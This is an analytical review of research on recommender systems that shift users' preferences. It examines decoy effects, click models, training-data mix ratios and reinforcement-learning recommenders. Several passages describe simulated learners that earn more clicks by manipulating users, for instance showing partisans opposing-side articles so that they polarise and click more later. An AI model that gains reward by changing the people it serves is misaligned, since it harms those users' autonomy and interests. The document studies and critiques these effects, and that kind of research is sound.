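LambdaFM complicates the picture. It scores each item separately, as DeepFM does, yet it has the highest manipulation score of the three. It takes nearly three favourite clicks per hundred pages away from users compared with DeepFM and earns the platform almost nothing in return. Zhu and colleagues take its low CTR and FCTR as a sign that not every departure from users' preferences is an effective manipulation. (What LambdaFM implies about model capacity is a separate matter.)

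Part of LambdaFM's lead may come from the way the study averages. Putting the CTR and FCTR averages into the formula gives 1.073 for DeepFM, 1.091 for SetRank and 1.094 for LambdaFM, which leaves SetRank and LambdaFM practically tied. All three results are lower than the published scores, probably because the published figures average the scores of individual pages. A page on which a model does better than the unbiased order counts as zero, so it cannot offset a page on which the model does worse. A model with erratic rankings therefore gets a higher score even if its errors cancel out.

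### Seduced, or still searching?

To explain how the click-seeking oracle wins, Zhu and colleagues follow one simulated user through two results, the user's favourite and one of middling appeal. After each result, they recompute how much the user prefers each item. The two preferences add up to 1.96 if the favourite comes first and 2.26, about 15 per cent more, if the middling result does. The individual values exceed 1, so they cannot be click probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues don't state their unit. They compare the result to the decoy effect, reasoning that a weaker item in front makes what follows look better.

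The resemblance is loose, and the example is closer to simple contrast, in which a good result looks better after a mediocre one. The example has no third option, and it doesn't establish that one result is worse than another in every respect.

A less sinister explanation is also possible, at least for search. People who find what they need at the top of the page tend to stop, and people who find something mediocre keep going. Early models of search behaviour went further and assumed that users scan down the page until their first click and then leave. A network that had learned from real logs to stop after a good result would produce more clicks when the best result comes late, because the simulated searcher would click on something disappointing first and then carry on. AICM can represent this habit, since its input includes the click on the previous result. The platform would gain clicks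 and the user would waste time, but nobody's preferences would have changed. The favourites' loss of clicks doesn't rule this out, because some searchers would give up before reaching them.

Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that "real users can also be heavily manipulated" is too strong for this experiment, because the clicks come from a model of real users. The click-seeking oracle picks whichever of 120 orders has the highest predicted clicks. If the model overestimates clicks for some unusual order, the oracle will tend to choose that order, and the simulation will overstate the clicks gained by reordering. AICM reportedly handles unfamiliar orders better than competing click models, which reduces this worry, but only an experiment with people could remove it.

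### Where the models put the favourite

Zhu and colleagues offer one more piece of evidence that SetRank steers more than DeepFM. They trained both on data from the click-seeking oracle alone and recorded the average position of each user's most and least preferred items among the five on the page. (The text calls this a mix ratio of zero, which by the paper's own definition would mean the opposite, data from the unbiased oracle alone. The argument only works if the data came from the click-seeking one.)

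| Model | Average position of the favourite | Average position of the least preferred item |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFM | 2.56 | 3.47 |
| SetRank | 3.00 | 3.00 |

An order based on preferences would put the user's favourite item in position 1 and the least preferred in position 5. SetRank's order is further from this than DeepFM's, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as more manipulation by SetRank.

A random shuffle of a five-item page would put every item at position 3, the middle, on average. SetRank's figures, 2.9990 and 2.9964, are almost exactly what a model would produce if its order had nothing to do with preference. A model that had learned to put weaker items ahead of the favourite should place the favourite below the middle. SetRank may do this on some pages and the reverse on others, depending on which items are present, and that would also average out at 3. Readers cannot tell from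 the table whether SetRank does this or simply failed to learn what users like. It would help a good deal to add rows for the click-seeking oracle's own average positions and for a random order, along with the click-through rates from the same runs.

### Do decoys work on people?

A 2019 experiment by Rafai and colleagues closely matches the transport example. It ran on a real flight-comparison website, where travellers also weigh time against price. Above its list of results, the site recommended the cheapest and the fastest flight. For some visitors, it added a third recommendation as a decoy, a flight that was no better than one of these two on either price or time but beat the other on one of them. The decoy was already in the full list, so the experiment changed only its prominence, which is all a reranker can change.

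The analysis covered 146,851 searches from 44,255 browsers, and a click through to a seller's site counted as a success. About 17 per cent of visitors clicked through at least once, with or without the decoy. (The paper's text and table give the two groups' figures, 16.9 and 17.3 per cent, in opposite order, but the difference is not significant either way.) Visitors chose the flight that the decoy was meant to help no more often than its competitor, at 2.0 against 2.1 per cent.

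The experiment cannot rule out a 3 per cent gain in clicks like the one in the transport example. Such a gain would be only about 0.5 percentage points, and the reported test statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.7 points on the overall rate. The experiment is more informative about the choice between target and competitor, where the margin of error allows an advantage of up to about a fifth. In the worked example, the coach ended up a third more likely to win than the train. An effect that large should have been detectable, although these travellers had an average of 38 flights to look through and the regret formula was applied to only three options.

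Rafai and colleagues also split the searches by price, device, length of the list and several other features. The target had a significant advantage in only one subgroup, people searching more than 28 days before departure (2.26 against 1.72 per cent). One such result is unsurprising with this many comparisons, and a Bayesian test of the same subgroup still somewhat favoured no effect.

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) had already reported 19 laboratory studies in which people could taste or see at least one quality of the product, or were told about it in words, instead of getting a number for every quality. None showed a decoy effect. In one study, people chose between cherry and grape drinks. Adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share who chose normal grape from 53 to 39 per cent, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

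They then tested the role of numbers directly, using gambles. When the odds appeared as percentages, a decoy raised the share of people choosing the risky gamble from 14 to 28 per cent. When the same odds appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24 to 26 per cent. With televisions, a decoy raised the target's share from 33 to 57 per cent when picture quality was a numerical rating. When people saw a sample image instead, the share fell from 53 to 35 per cent, but a much larger repeat found no effect of images in either direction.

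If this is right, decoys should have less effect on a page of thumbnails or in a queue of songs than in a table of prices and ratings. This explanation does not account for the flight result, because flights have numbers for both time and price. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* offers a different account of some of the failures with visual material. Its experiments found robust effects with star shapes, and it argues that the decoy has to be clearly inferior to the target as a whole item. On that view, people must be able to tell that the decoy is worse, which is easier with three items on a slide than with one poor flight among dozens.

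Other laboratory studies also find the effect, but with limits. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found it in choices between risky options, but it was smaller than earlier work had suggested and differed greatly between people. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, the strength of the effect depended on how well the manipulated feature predicted the outcome people cared about. If a platform used decoys constantly, its users might therefore learn that looking better than a neighbouring item means little, whereas the simulated traveller cannot learn this because it always applies the same regret formula.

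The best field evidence that decoys work comes from supermarkets. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases in Britain and found that shoppers were more likely to buy a given wine when an inferior alternative was also on offer. The choice sets were large and the customers spent their own money, which addresses two common criticisms of laboratory studies. However, the data are purchase records, so other differences in what was on offer could have contributed to the result, and the wines were not arranged by a recommender.

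*Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment by Eickhoff that bears on search, the setting of the second simulation. Crowd workers rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when it appeared with an even worse one. They were labelling documents in an annotation tool, and people who want an answer may behave differently.

Personalisation may even reverse the effect. Mousavi, Bockstedt and Adamopoulos (2021), in *Personalization and the Decoy Effect*, ran a controlled experiment with a working film recommender. Adding a decoy made personalised recommendations less effective but did not harm non-personalised ones. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, the full account of this research, reports that a decoy reduced demand for the target when recommendations were personalised and increased it when they were not. The suggested reason is that people expect more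 of a list made for them, and a plainly inferior film on it makes them doubt the system. Neither of the simulated users in the slate experiments could react this way, because their click probabilities depend on the items and have no term for trust in the recommender. A bad recommendation can therefore make its neighbours look better to them without reducing their trust in the system.

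## How tracking recent behaviour shifts what users click

In the slate experiments, the simulated user starts afresh on every page. In a music queue, a folk listener's click on a dance track enters her history, and a recommender that uses recent clicks will then recommend more dance music, giving her more chances to acquire a taste for it. A recommender that ignores recent clicks will continue to treat her as a folk listener, as it did when she opened the app.

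In two sequential experiments on this loop, Zhu and colleagues compared models that use the clicks made during a session against models that don't.

### A viewer with limited time

The first experiment uses hand-written users and 100 items, ten in each of ten topics. A user has a preference for each topic, which can change only when the user sees that topic. Every item also has a quality that the recommender can't observe, and some topics have better items on average. The user starts with a fixed amount of time. Each item uses up some of that time, but better items use less, so users who get them stay longer. In each of up to 20 rounds, the recommender picks one item from ten random candidates.

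Half of the training data came from the unbiased oracle and half from a planning oracle. For each candidate, the planning oracle estimates the total clicks it would collect by recommending that candidate's topic in every later round, given the topic's average quality. Zhu and colleagues then trained two models to predict clicks. One, labelled DNN, is a plain neural network that uses only user and item features. The other adds a GRU, which summarises what the user has clicked so far in the session.

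| Recommendations by | CTR | FCTR | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased oracle | 0.3633 | 0.6692 | 0.0024 |
| DNN | 0.3725 | 0.5283 | 0.0074 |
| GRU | 0.3827 | 0.3195 | 0.0140 |
| Planning oracle | 0.3860 | 0.2801 | 0.0203 |

The GRU gets 2.7 per cent more clicks than the DNN, and it has a much lower FCTR and nearly twice the preference shift. Each oracle supplied half of the data, but the GRU's FCTR is 90 per cent of the way from the unbiased oracle's to the planner's, compared with 36 per cent for the DNN's. The two models perform almost equally well on the usual offline test. The chance of scoring a clicked item above an unclicked one is 0.623 for the GRU and 0.619 for the DNN.

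FCTR in this experiment probably measures how often the recommender offered a favourite. When a slate holds a single item, the share of clicks that fall on favourites is either 1 or 0, however likely the user is to click, so the average over many rounds is the share of rounds in which the item offered was a favourite. The unbiased oracle's figure fits this reading. If a user's favourites are the ten items in their best-liked topic, ten random candidates will include at least one of them 66.95 per cent of the time, and the oracle's FCTR is 66.92 per cent. So it seems that the GRU offered users their favourite topic less often, not that users passed it over. This reading also means that multiplying CTR by FCTR doesn't give favourite clicks here.

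### Losing clicks early and gaining them later

The planning oracle gets fewer clicks than the unbiased oracle in the first nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards. Zhu and colleagues count users who have run out of time as not clicking, so both click rates tend to fall as users leave, but the planning oracle's falls more slowly.

Suppose a viewer has ten units of time. Comedy clips use two units each and get a click half the time, while documentaries use one unit each and get a click 40 per cent of the time. Comedy gets 2.5 clicks on average over five rounds, after which the viewer's time runs out. Documentaries average only 2 clicks over the first five rounds, but 4 by the tenth. A recommender therefore chooses comedy if it maximises the next click and documentaries if it plans ahead.

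The viewer's tastes never changed in this example. Zhu and colleagues say the planner gains its late advantage partly by actively changing users' preferences, and preferences do shift most under the planner. But the time budget alone could produce the same pattern. Rerunning the simulation with users' preferences frozen would show how much of the gain depends on changing them.

It's also hard to say whether moving users to higher-quality topics harms them. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition it is manipulation, since preferences change and clicks rise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a narrower view. It treats preference change as natural and objects to large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system, especially if they leave the person worse off. The simulation has no variable for whether users end up worse off. "Quality" only determines how much of the user's time an item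 takes, so it could represent a soap opera full of cliffhangers or a well-made documentary that many viewers would welcome being steered towards.

### Game players, with and without their recent clicks

The second experiment replaces the hand-written user with one from RL4RS, a simulator built from user feedback in NetEase's most popular games. A neural network predicts the probability of each click from the user's fixed features, the slate and the list of items the user has clicked so far. The simulator adds newly clicked items to this list after each round, and nothing else about the user changes.

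The number of possible slates is too large for an oracle to try them all, so Zhu and colleagues trained a click-seeking one with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It practised on the simulated users, adding one item at a time to a list and receiving the number of clicks as its reward once the list was complete. All the training data for the results below came from this oracle. (On data mostly from the unbiased oracle, the pattern reverses.)

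GRU, DIN and BERT4Rec each come in two versions. The static version keeps the click history as it was at the start of the session, and the dynamic version adds each new click. Comparing these versions is cleaner than comparing DNN with GRU, because only the network's input changes. The last two columns convert the averages into approximate clicks per hundred items shown, using CTR times FCTR for favourites.

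| Recommendations by | CTR | FCTR | Preference shift | Clicks on favourites | Clicks on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased oracle | 0.4375 | 0.9998 | 0.6495 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| GRU, static | 0.4643 | 0.6967 | 0.7575 | 32.3 | 14.1 |
| GRU, dynamic | 0.4855 | 0.6373 | 0.7655 | 30.9 | 17.6 |
| DIN, static | 0.4534 | 0.6917 | 0.7566 | 31.4 | 14.0 |
| DIN, dynamic | 0.4811 | 0.6738 | 0.7640 | 32.4 | 15.7 |
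| BERT4Rec, static | 0.4574 | 0.6947 | 0.7558 | 31.8 | 14.0 |
| BERT4Rec, dynamic | 0.4947 | 0.6106 | 0.7687 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| PPO oracle | 0.5515 | 0.5678 | 0.7736 | 31.3 | 23.8 |

Tracking recent clicks raises CTR and lowers FCTR in all three designs. The effect is largest for BERT4Rec, which gets 8 per cent more clicks. Per hundred items shown, its users make about 1.6 fewer clicks on favourites and 5.3 more on everything else, so most of the new clicks are additional and a smaller share replace clicks on favourites.

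With DIN, clicks on favourites rise by about one per hundred. FCTR falls only because clicks on other items rise faster, so someone who looked only at FCTR would conclude that users clicked on fewer favourites. The approximation could be off by one click, but the figures give no sign of a drop in clicks on favourites when the model began tracking users' recent behaviour.

The gap between the unbiased oracle and all six models is much larger. Whether or not they use recent clicks, the models get between 11 and 14 fewer favourite clicks per hundred items than the oracle. The oracle's FCTR of 0.9998 means it fills its slates almost entirely with favourites. In the search experiment, every ranking method ordered the same kinds of random pages, but here the recommender also has wide control over what the user sees.

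Tracking recent clicks increases preference shift only slightly. Preference shift is already 0.6495 when the unbiased oracle keeps offering people what they liked at the start. The static models raise it by about 0.11, and tracking recent clicks adds another 0.007 to 0.013. All three differences are in the same direction, but the published table has no error bars.

The high starting value may come from how the simulated user works. In the game logs, a click on a sword is evidence that the player likes swords, and the network learned such patterns to predict clicks. In the simulation, a click on a sword that the recommender has drawn causes the simulated player to behave like someone who clicks on swords. A real player might click once out of curiosity and keep the same tastes. The simulator can't make this distinction, so it may well exaggerate how much people change.

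### Following a user or moving one

A dynamic model could get its extra clicks by leading users toward new content or by keeping up with users whose tastes are changing anyway. FCTR doesn't show which, because it counts only the favourites a user had at the start. A model that perfectly served a user whose tastes had changed would score badly.

The offline results suggest that tracking recent behaviour explains a good part of the gain. With recent clicks, the chance that a model scores a clicked item above an unclicked one rises from about 0.83 to 0.93 in all three designs. This big improvement is unsurprising, because the simulated user's choices depend on those recent clicks, which the static models don't receive.

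Keeping up can still move people. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's preferences $p$ and an item $q$ as arrows of length 1. The person's liking for the item is $p^\top q$, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and negative when the person dislikes the item. Seeing the item changes the person's preferences to

$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q$$

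rescaled to length 1, where $\eta$ sets how impressionable the person is. People therefore move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. Take a listener whose liking for a dance track starts at 0.5, with $\eta$ at 0.1. If the app plays that track every time, her liking rises to 0.83 after ten plays and 0.97 after twenty. The app has planned nothing, and it didn't even find the best track for her. In this model, repeating anything a person mildly likes eventually earns almost the maximum rating, so high ratings are poor evidence that a recommender understood someone. (Real listeners also get bored, which this model leaves out.)

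Users may also resist a platform's influence. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a person who always clicks ends up with a weighted average of their original opinion and the one the platform promotes. For example, someone who starts at −1 (against an issue) and sees only articles at +1 would settle at 0.2 if their original opinion had a weight of 0.4. The same person can prevent this drift by gradually using the platform less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their preferences. In Zhu and colleagues' model, users can run out of time, but they don't notice changes in themselves and so don't resist them.

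On a live platform, some clicks that look like the result of steering could instead reflect tastes users already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a category rarely shows that category, and so rarely gets the clicks that would correct the mistake. In the paper's field experiment, a temporary campaign broke this cycle, and the recommendations stayed different afterwards because the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign. Zhu and colleagues' experiments have no hidden tastes of this kind, because each simulated user's initial scores cover the whole catalogue.

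### When the reward is the long run

Unlike any of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning can be rewarded for a click that comes ten rounds after a recommendation. It learns a policy, a rule for what to recommend in each situation, that maximises its total reward over a series of recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that such a system may learn to change people's opinions because doing so leads them to click more.

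The argument starts with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. Both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A causal account of recommendation must therefore include a hidden variable for what the user cares about. It must also include an arrow from each recommendation to that variable, because reading can change a person's interests.

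A recommendation can now increase the system's reward in two ways. It can get a click directly, as the designers intended, or it can change the user's interests so that later clicks are more likely. The causal literature calls this indirect path an instrumental control incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the path exists and some change in the user would raise the expected reward. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' interests.

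Some proposed fixes for systems that tamper with their own reward don't help here, because the person has changed while the reward still counts clicks as intended. Engineers also can't hide people's responses from the system, because a reinforcement learner with no record of past clicks can't learn which recommendations work.

To test whether an algorithm would find this path, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated runs of 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users differed in how likely they were to click on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a click probability of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the others. Based on research on polarisation, they assumed that an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a probability of 0.75. Centrists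 did not react this way. The learner used the basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each choice. They chose it over the deep-learning version common in industry because it provably converges towards the best policy.

Across 10,000 test runs per user, the policy for left-wing users had three phases. For about the first quarter of a run, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing articles to identify the user. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely click on. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right reversed, and the results also held for partisan users who were not included in training. The centrist user got recommendations close to their initial preferences.

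Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each right-wing article multiplies the strong-left user's interest in left-wing articles by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get 0.7 clicks and then 17.25, almost 18 in total. In a run of eight articles or fewer, starting with right-wing articles would not increase total clicks.

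This is good evidence that a learner will find a way to earn more reward by changing people if one exists. It doesn't show that one exists for real people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule into their simulated users. They also report that a crude policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of each run and then sticking with whichever source had done best. They find this worrying because the algorithm kept converging on tampering even though other policies did about as well. But random recommendations include some from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarised users a little by accident and then earned reward from it. Under their own definition of tampering, the right comparison is with the same algorithm trained on users whose opinions never change, which the centrist comes closest to providing.

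### Longer horizons add some incentives and remove others

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a simpler example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this makes him like them, so each later one earns 100. The system breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. They also prove a more general version for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change can't be reversed. If the best long-run average reward from the changed person is higher than from the unchanged one, changing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon.

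Looking only one step ahead also has a drawback. A recommender that does so always chooses clickbait, which wins the next click but makes people trust the recommendations less. A longer horizon lets the system account for that loss of trust, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes an even starker case. If the only aim is an immediate response, the best policy is to send every notification, regardless of how this affects people's willingness to receive more. The paper's long-horizon learner takes that later effect into account.

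The length of the horizon thus matters less than whether the harm eventually lowers the reward. Annoyed users leave, so a long-horizon system learns to avoid annoying them. But Bob the conspiracy theorist is satisfied and stays, so the harm to him doesn't lower the reward.

### An incentive or a by-product

Zhu and colleagues' planning oracle has an incentive to change users wherever that would bring more clicks later. PPO, as they describe it, has a weaker incentive because its reward arrives at the end of each list and so mainly trains it to fill a list. GRU, DIN and BERT4Rec are trained only to predict clicks. Their training doesn't reward making users easier to please, so any change they cause in users would be a by-product of predicting what worked for the oracle that collected their data.

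Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" more broadly, for any objective whose best policies all change people compared with how they would have developed without the system. An objective that rewarded only random behaviour would count if random recommendations happened to alter people's tastes. The causal approach that Kasirzadeh and Evans follow would call that a side effect. The broader usage is safer for users, because side effects can be as serious as planned ones, but the narrower usage helps engineers more because changing the objective can remove an incentive while a side effect may remain. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which proposes a penalty for such changes, notes that even one-step systems can influence people in systematically undesirable ways.

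An incentive to change users can also come from outside the model. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that adding meta-learning, an outer process that tunes how a model learns, could lead a system to improve its results by changing its own users. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues argue similarly that a company's cycle of retraining and tuning may favour manipulative strategies even when every model in it aims at short-term metrics. A company that tested the six models above and kept the one with the most clicks would keep the dynamic BERT4Rec, which also has the lowest FCTR and the largest preference shift of the six. The company could make this choice without anyone intending those effects, and the model would still only be predicting clicks.

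Someone could also manipulate users deliberately. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, to warn about future misuse without claiming that it was already happening.

Researchers still pursue long-run engagement, as the title of *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) shows. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the live gains at YouTube were small, with a reinforcement-learned component changing watch time by less than one per cent in tests. The component learned from logs, so it can't evaluate a video in a situation where the earlier system never showed it. Kasirzadeh and Evans' algorithm could train on an unlimited number of simulated partisans, whereas a system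 that learns from logs would probably have to piece together a tampering strategy from what the earlier system had already done. This makes sudden tampering less likely but offers less protection against gradual drift over many rounds of retraining. A test that measures only watch time would count that drift as an improvement.

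## How training data passes steering on to the next model

A recommender that only predicts clicks can still steer people if its training data came from a recommender that steered them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by varying the mix ratio, the share of training data that the click-seeking oracle collected, and training the same models at each setting. They don't explain how a model comes to reproduce the behaviour of the policy that collected its data. The derivation below is a reconstruction that relies only on the fact that these models learn to predict logged clicks.

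### From an old ordering to a new score

Let $c(i,S)$ be the probability that a user clicks on item $i$ in slate $S$, where $S$ includes the order of the items. Let $w(S \mid i)$ be the share of item $i$'s appearances in the log that were in that slate. A pointwise model has no information about the rest of the slate, so the best it can do is predict the item's average click rate:

$$s(i) = \sum_S w(S \mid i)\,c(i,S)$$

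The old policy determined $w$. If it usually put an item first, or next to a much worse one, the item got extra clicks because of its placement, and the new model will score it highly in every slate. Averaging does no harm if all items have appeared in the same variety of positions and with the same variety of other items, as in a log of randomly ordered slates.

When both oracles show each item equally often, the score at a mix ratio of $\alpha$ is

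$$s_\alpha(i) = (1-\alpha)\,c_U(i) + \alpha\,c_G(i)$$

where $c_U(i)$ and $c_G(i)$ are the item's average click rates in the logs of the unbiased and the click-seeking oracle. A reranker also receives the other candidates, so it can learn a separate average for each set of companions.

The transport example shows the difference. Suppose half the slates hold the train, the coach and the bad coach, and the other half have the stopping train instead of the bad coach. The click probabilities that Zhu and colleagues published for each order then give these predicted click rates:

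| Mix ratio | Pointwise, all slates: train / coach | Reranker, bad coach present: train / coach | Reranker, bad coach absent: train / coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 / 0.243 | 0.380 / 0.240 | 0.265 / 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 / 0.280 | 0.285 / 0.315 | 0.265 / 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.228 / 0.318 | 0.190 / 0.390 | 0.265 / 0.245 |

The pointwise model puts the coach above the train in every slate once the mix ratio reaches about 0.47. The reranker switches at about 0.41, but only when the bad coach is present. Without the bad coach, the two oracles order the slate the same way, so the mix ratio makes no difference.

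Much of what the models inherit here comes from the train's position at the bottom of the list. An engineer who logs positions can correct for this, but an item's neighbours would still affect its score.

### What happens as the click-seeking share grows

In the transport experiment, both models get more clicks and a lower FCTR as the mix ratio rises from 0 to 1. DeepFM's results change smoothly, while SetRank's change abruptly. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues place the abrupt change between 0.4 and 0.6. For the revision, they increased the number of item groups from 50 to 100 and now report a sudden change "somewhere around the mix ratio of 0.4 and 0.8", which could mean one jump in that range or two.

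They don't explain why only SetRank jumps. In the reconstruction, a single pair of items switches places abruptly in both kinds of model, so a smooth curve must come from different groups switching at different ratios. The reranker's switching point depends largely on position effects, which are the same in every group, so many groups may switch together. The pointwise model's switching point also depends on how far the favourite leads in slates without a decoy, which varies with the random times and prices. This is only a guess, and unstable training could also cause a jump. Training several times at each ratio would help distinguish the two explanations. If the jump is real, a platform could see little change in its reranker for a long time while steered clicks build up in the logs, then a sudden large change.

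In the search-log experiment, DeepFM, LambdaFM and SetRank all move towards the click-seeking oracle as its share of the data grows, with more clicks and a lower FCTR. The averaging formula fits this experiment well because both oracles order the same kinds of random pages. But with only ten pages per user, an average item appeared about five times and got about one click, so even a model trained on purely unbiased logs would misjudge many preferences. The gap between a trained model and the unbiased oracle includes both these errors and inherited steering, so the fair baseline for inherited steering is the same model trained at a mix ratio of 0.

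In the game simulation, Zhu and colleagues varied the ratio from 0.2 to 1. When the click-seeking PPO oracle supplied most or all of the data, the dynamic models, which track recent clicks, steered more than the static ones. When the unbiased oracle supplied most of the data, the static models got more clicks and had a lower FCTR and a larger preference shift than the dynamic ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the unbiased oracle ignores recent clicks when it chooses a slate, so a model that tracks them may overfit to irrelevant information and perform worse.

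The averaging argument offers another explanation. The unbiased oracle shows almost nothing but favourites, so nearly all the log's data on other items comes from PPO's slates, even when PPO supplied only a fifth of the data. Those slates also got more clicks than the unbiased oracle's. A static model could therefore learn to rate PPO's items higher regardless of the session. A dynamic model can learn that people click on them more after the kind of session PPO creates, and recommend favourites otherwise. On this account, the dynamic models trained on mostly unbiased data got fewer clicks because they followed the unbiased oracle more closely, not because they were worse models. If this is right, a small amount of data from a click-seeking policy can have a large effect when it is the only data on unfavoured items.

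### Which end of the scale is which

By definition, a mix ratio of 1 means that all the training data came from the click-seeking oracle. Zhu and colleagues follow this definition when they report that FCTR falls as the ratio rises. But three passages about the search-log experiment make sense only if 1 means all unbiased data:

- They report that SetRank has the highest FCTR when the ratio is "very close to 1.0", and explain that it fits unbiased data better when the data is "clean of manipulations".
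- For their comparison of where the models place the favourite, they set the ratio to zero and describe the data as "purely greedy".
- They report that DeepFM at 0.1 steers more than SetRank at 0.2, as evidence that the data matters. By the definition, DeepFM had the cleaner data, so the example would count against their point.

All three were already in the first version. The best way to read them is to follow their descriptions of the data and ignore the numbers. On this reading, SetRank follows users' preferences best when the data is nearly clean and steers more than DeepFM when most of the data is click-seeking. DeepFM trained on 90 per cent click-seeking data steers more than SetRank trained on 80 per cent. This reading agrees with the transport experiment, where SetRank steered more than DeepFM on purely click-seeking data, and with the reversal in the game simulation. Read literally,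 the numbers would mean that SetRank preserves favourites best on the most heavily steered data, which contradicts Zhu and colleagues' conclusions.

A modest change in the logs could plausibly outweigh the choice between DeepFM and SetRank. At a mix ratio of 0.5, the two models' FCTRs differ by 0.017, and the two oracles' by 0.288. If a model's FCTR changed linearly from one oracle's value to the other's, six percentage points more click-seeking data would lower it by as much as switching from DeepFM to SetRank. The models' FCTRs don't span the full gap between the oracles, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

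A platform can't look up its own mix ratio, because its logs don't record what users would have preferred without recommendations. Real logs probably lie well inside the range that Zhu and colleagues tested, since no deployed recommender can try every order of the items on a page on a perfect model of the user.

### Ratings instead of clicks

Suppose a platform trained its recommender on users' answers to a question such as "how much did you want to see this?" If users give item $i$ the same rating $v(i)$ whatever surrounds it, its average rating across slates is also $v(i)$, however the old policy arranged them. The new model would then inherit no steering towards unfavoured items.

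Real ratings are not that independent. A decoy can raise them too, as it did among the crowd workers in Eickhoff's experiment, and people can rate only what a recommender has shown them.

Clicks and ratings lead to different rankings in practice. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 662 US Facebook users to share their screens and rate posts from people that appeared among the first 60 in their News Feed, from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Posts that users rated higher tended to rank higher, but among posts that a user rated equally, those from friends of another race ranked lower. Posts in the lowest quarter of ratings from friends of the user's own race ranked nearly as high as posts in the second quarter from friends of another race.

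Some participants may have rated posts from friends of another race generously to look unprejudiced. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom they asked about its purpose guessed. The audit could only observe Facebook's rankings from outside, so it doesn't show that training on ratings would have removed the gap. (Field experiments that rank posts by users' stated preferences are more direct evidence.)

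### Quick choices and careful ones

Agan and colleagues think the gap arises because people scroll through a feed quickly and with little thought. In their model, a post has a utility $u$ for the user, $g$ is 1 if the post comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is a bias that is larger when people choose quickly. The probability of a click is

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{e^{u(1-bg)}}{1+e^{u(1-bg)}}$$

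As written, the formula lowers the click rate only for posts that the user is more likely than not to click. For other posts $u$ is negative, so the bias raises the click rate. With $b$ at 0.2, a post with an 18 per cent chance of a click would have a 23 per cent chance if it came from an outsider. The slip doesn't affect the experiments, which don't use the formula.

In the main laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name Agan and colleagues assigned at random to signal race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. Participants with fifteen minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender belonged to their own group, and those with five minutes were 3.1 points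 more likely. Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same held-out participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films from own-group recommenders 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the other algorithm ranked them about one place higher.

The names were random, so they were unrelated to the films' quality. The algorithm learned to promote films for an irrelevant feature of their presentation, much as a pointwise model learns to promote an item that used to appear next to a decoy. But here the bias came from the participants, not from steering by an earlier recommender, so even logs from an unbiased policy can teach a model to promote things people don't favour.

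Ranking can also magnify a small bias. Agan and colleagues' algorithm, like the pointwise model, predicts the average click rate of similar items, which removes the random variation between items but leaves the bias. In a simulation, they assume a difference of 0.01 in click rates between two groups, variation of 0.01 from features the algorithm can observe and variation of 0.05 from everything else. If the two variation figures are standard deviations, and one item is drawn at random from each group, the favoured group's item has the higher actual click rate about 55 per cent of the time but the higher predicted rate 76 per cent of the time.

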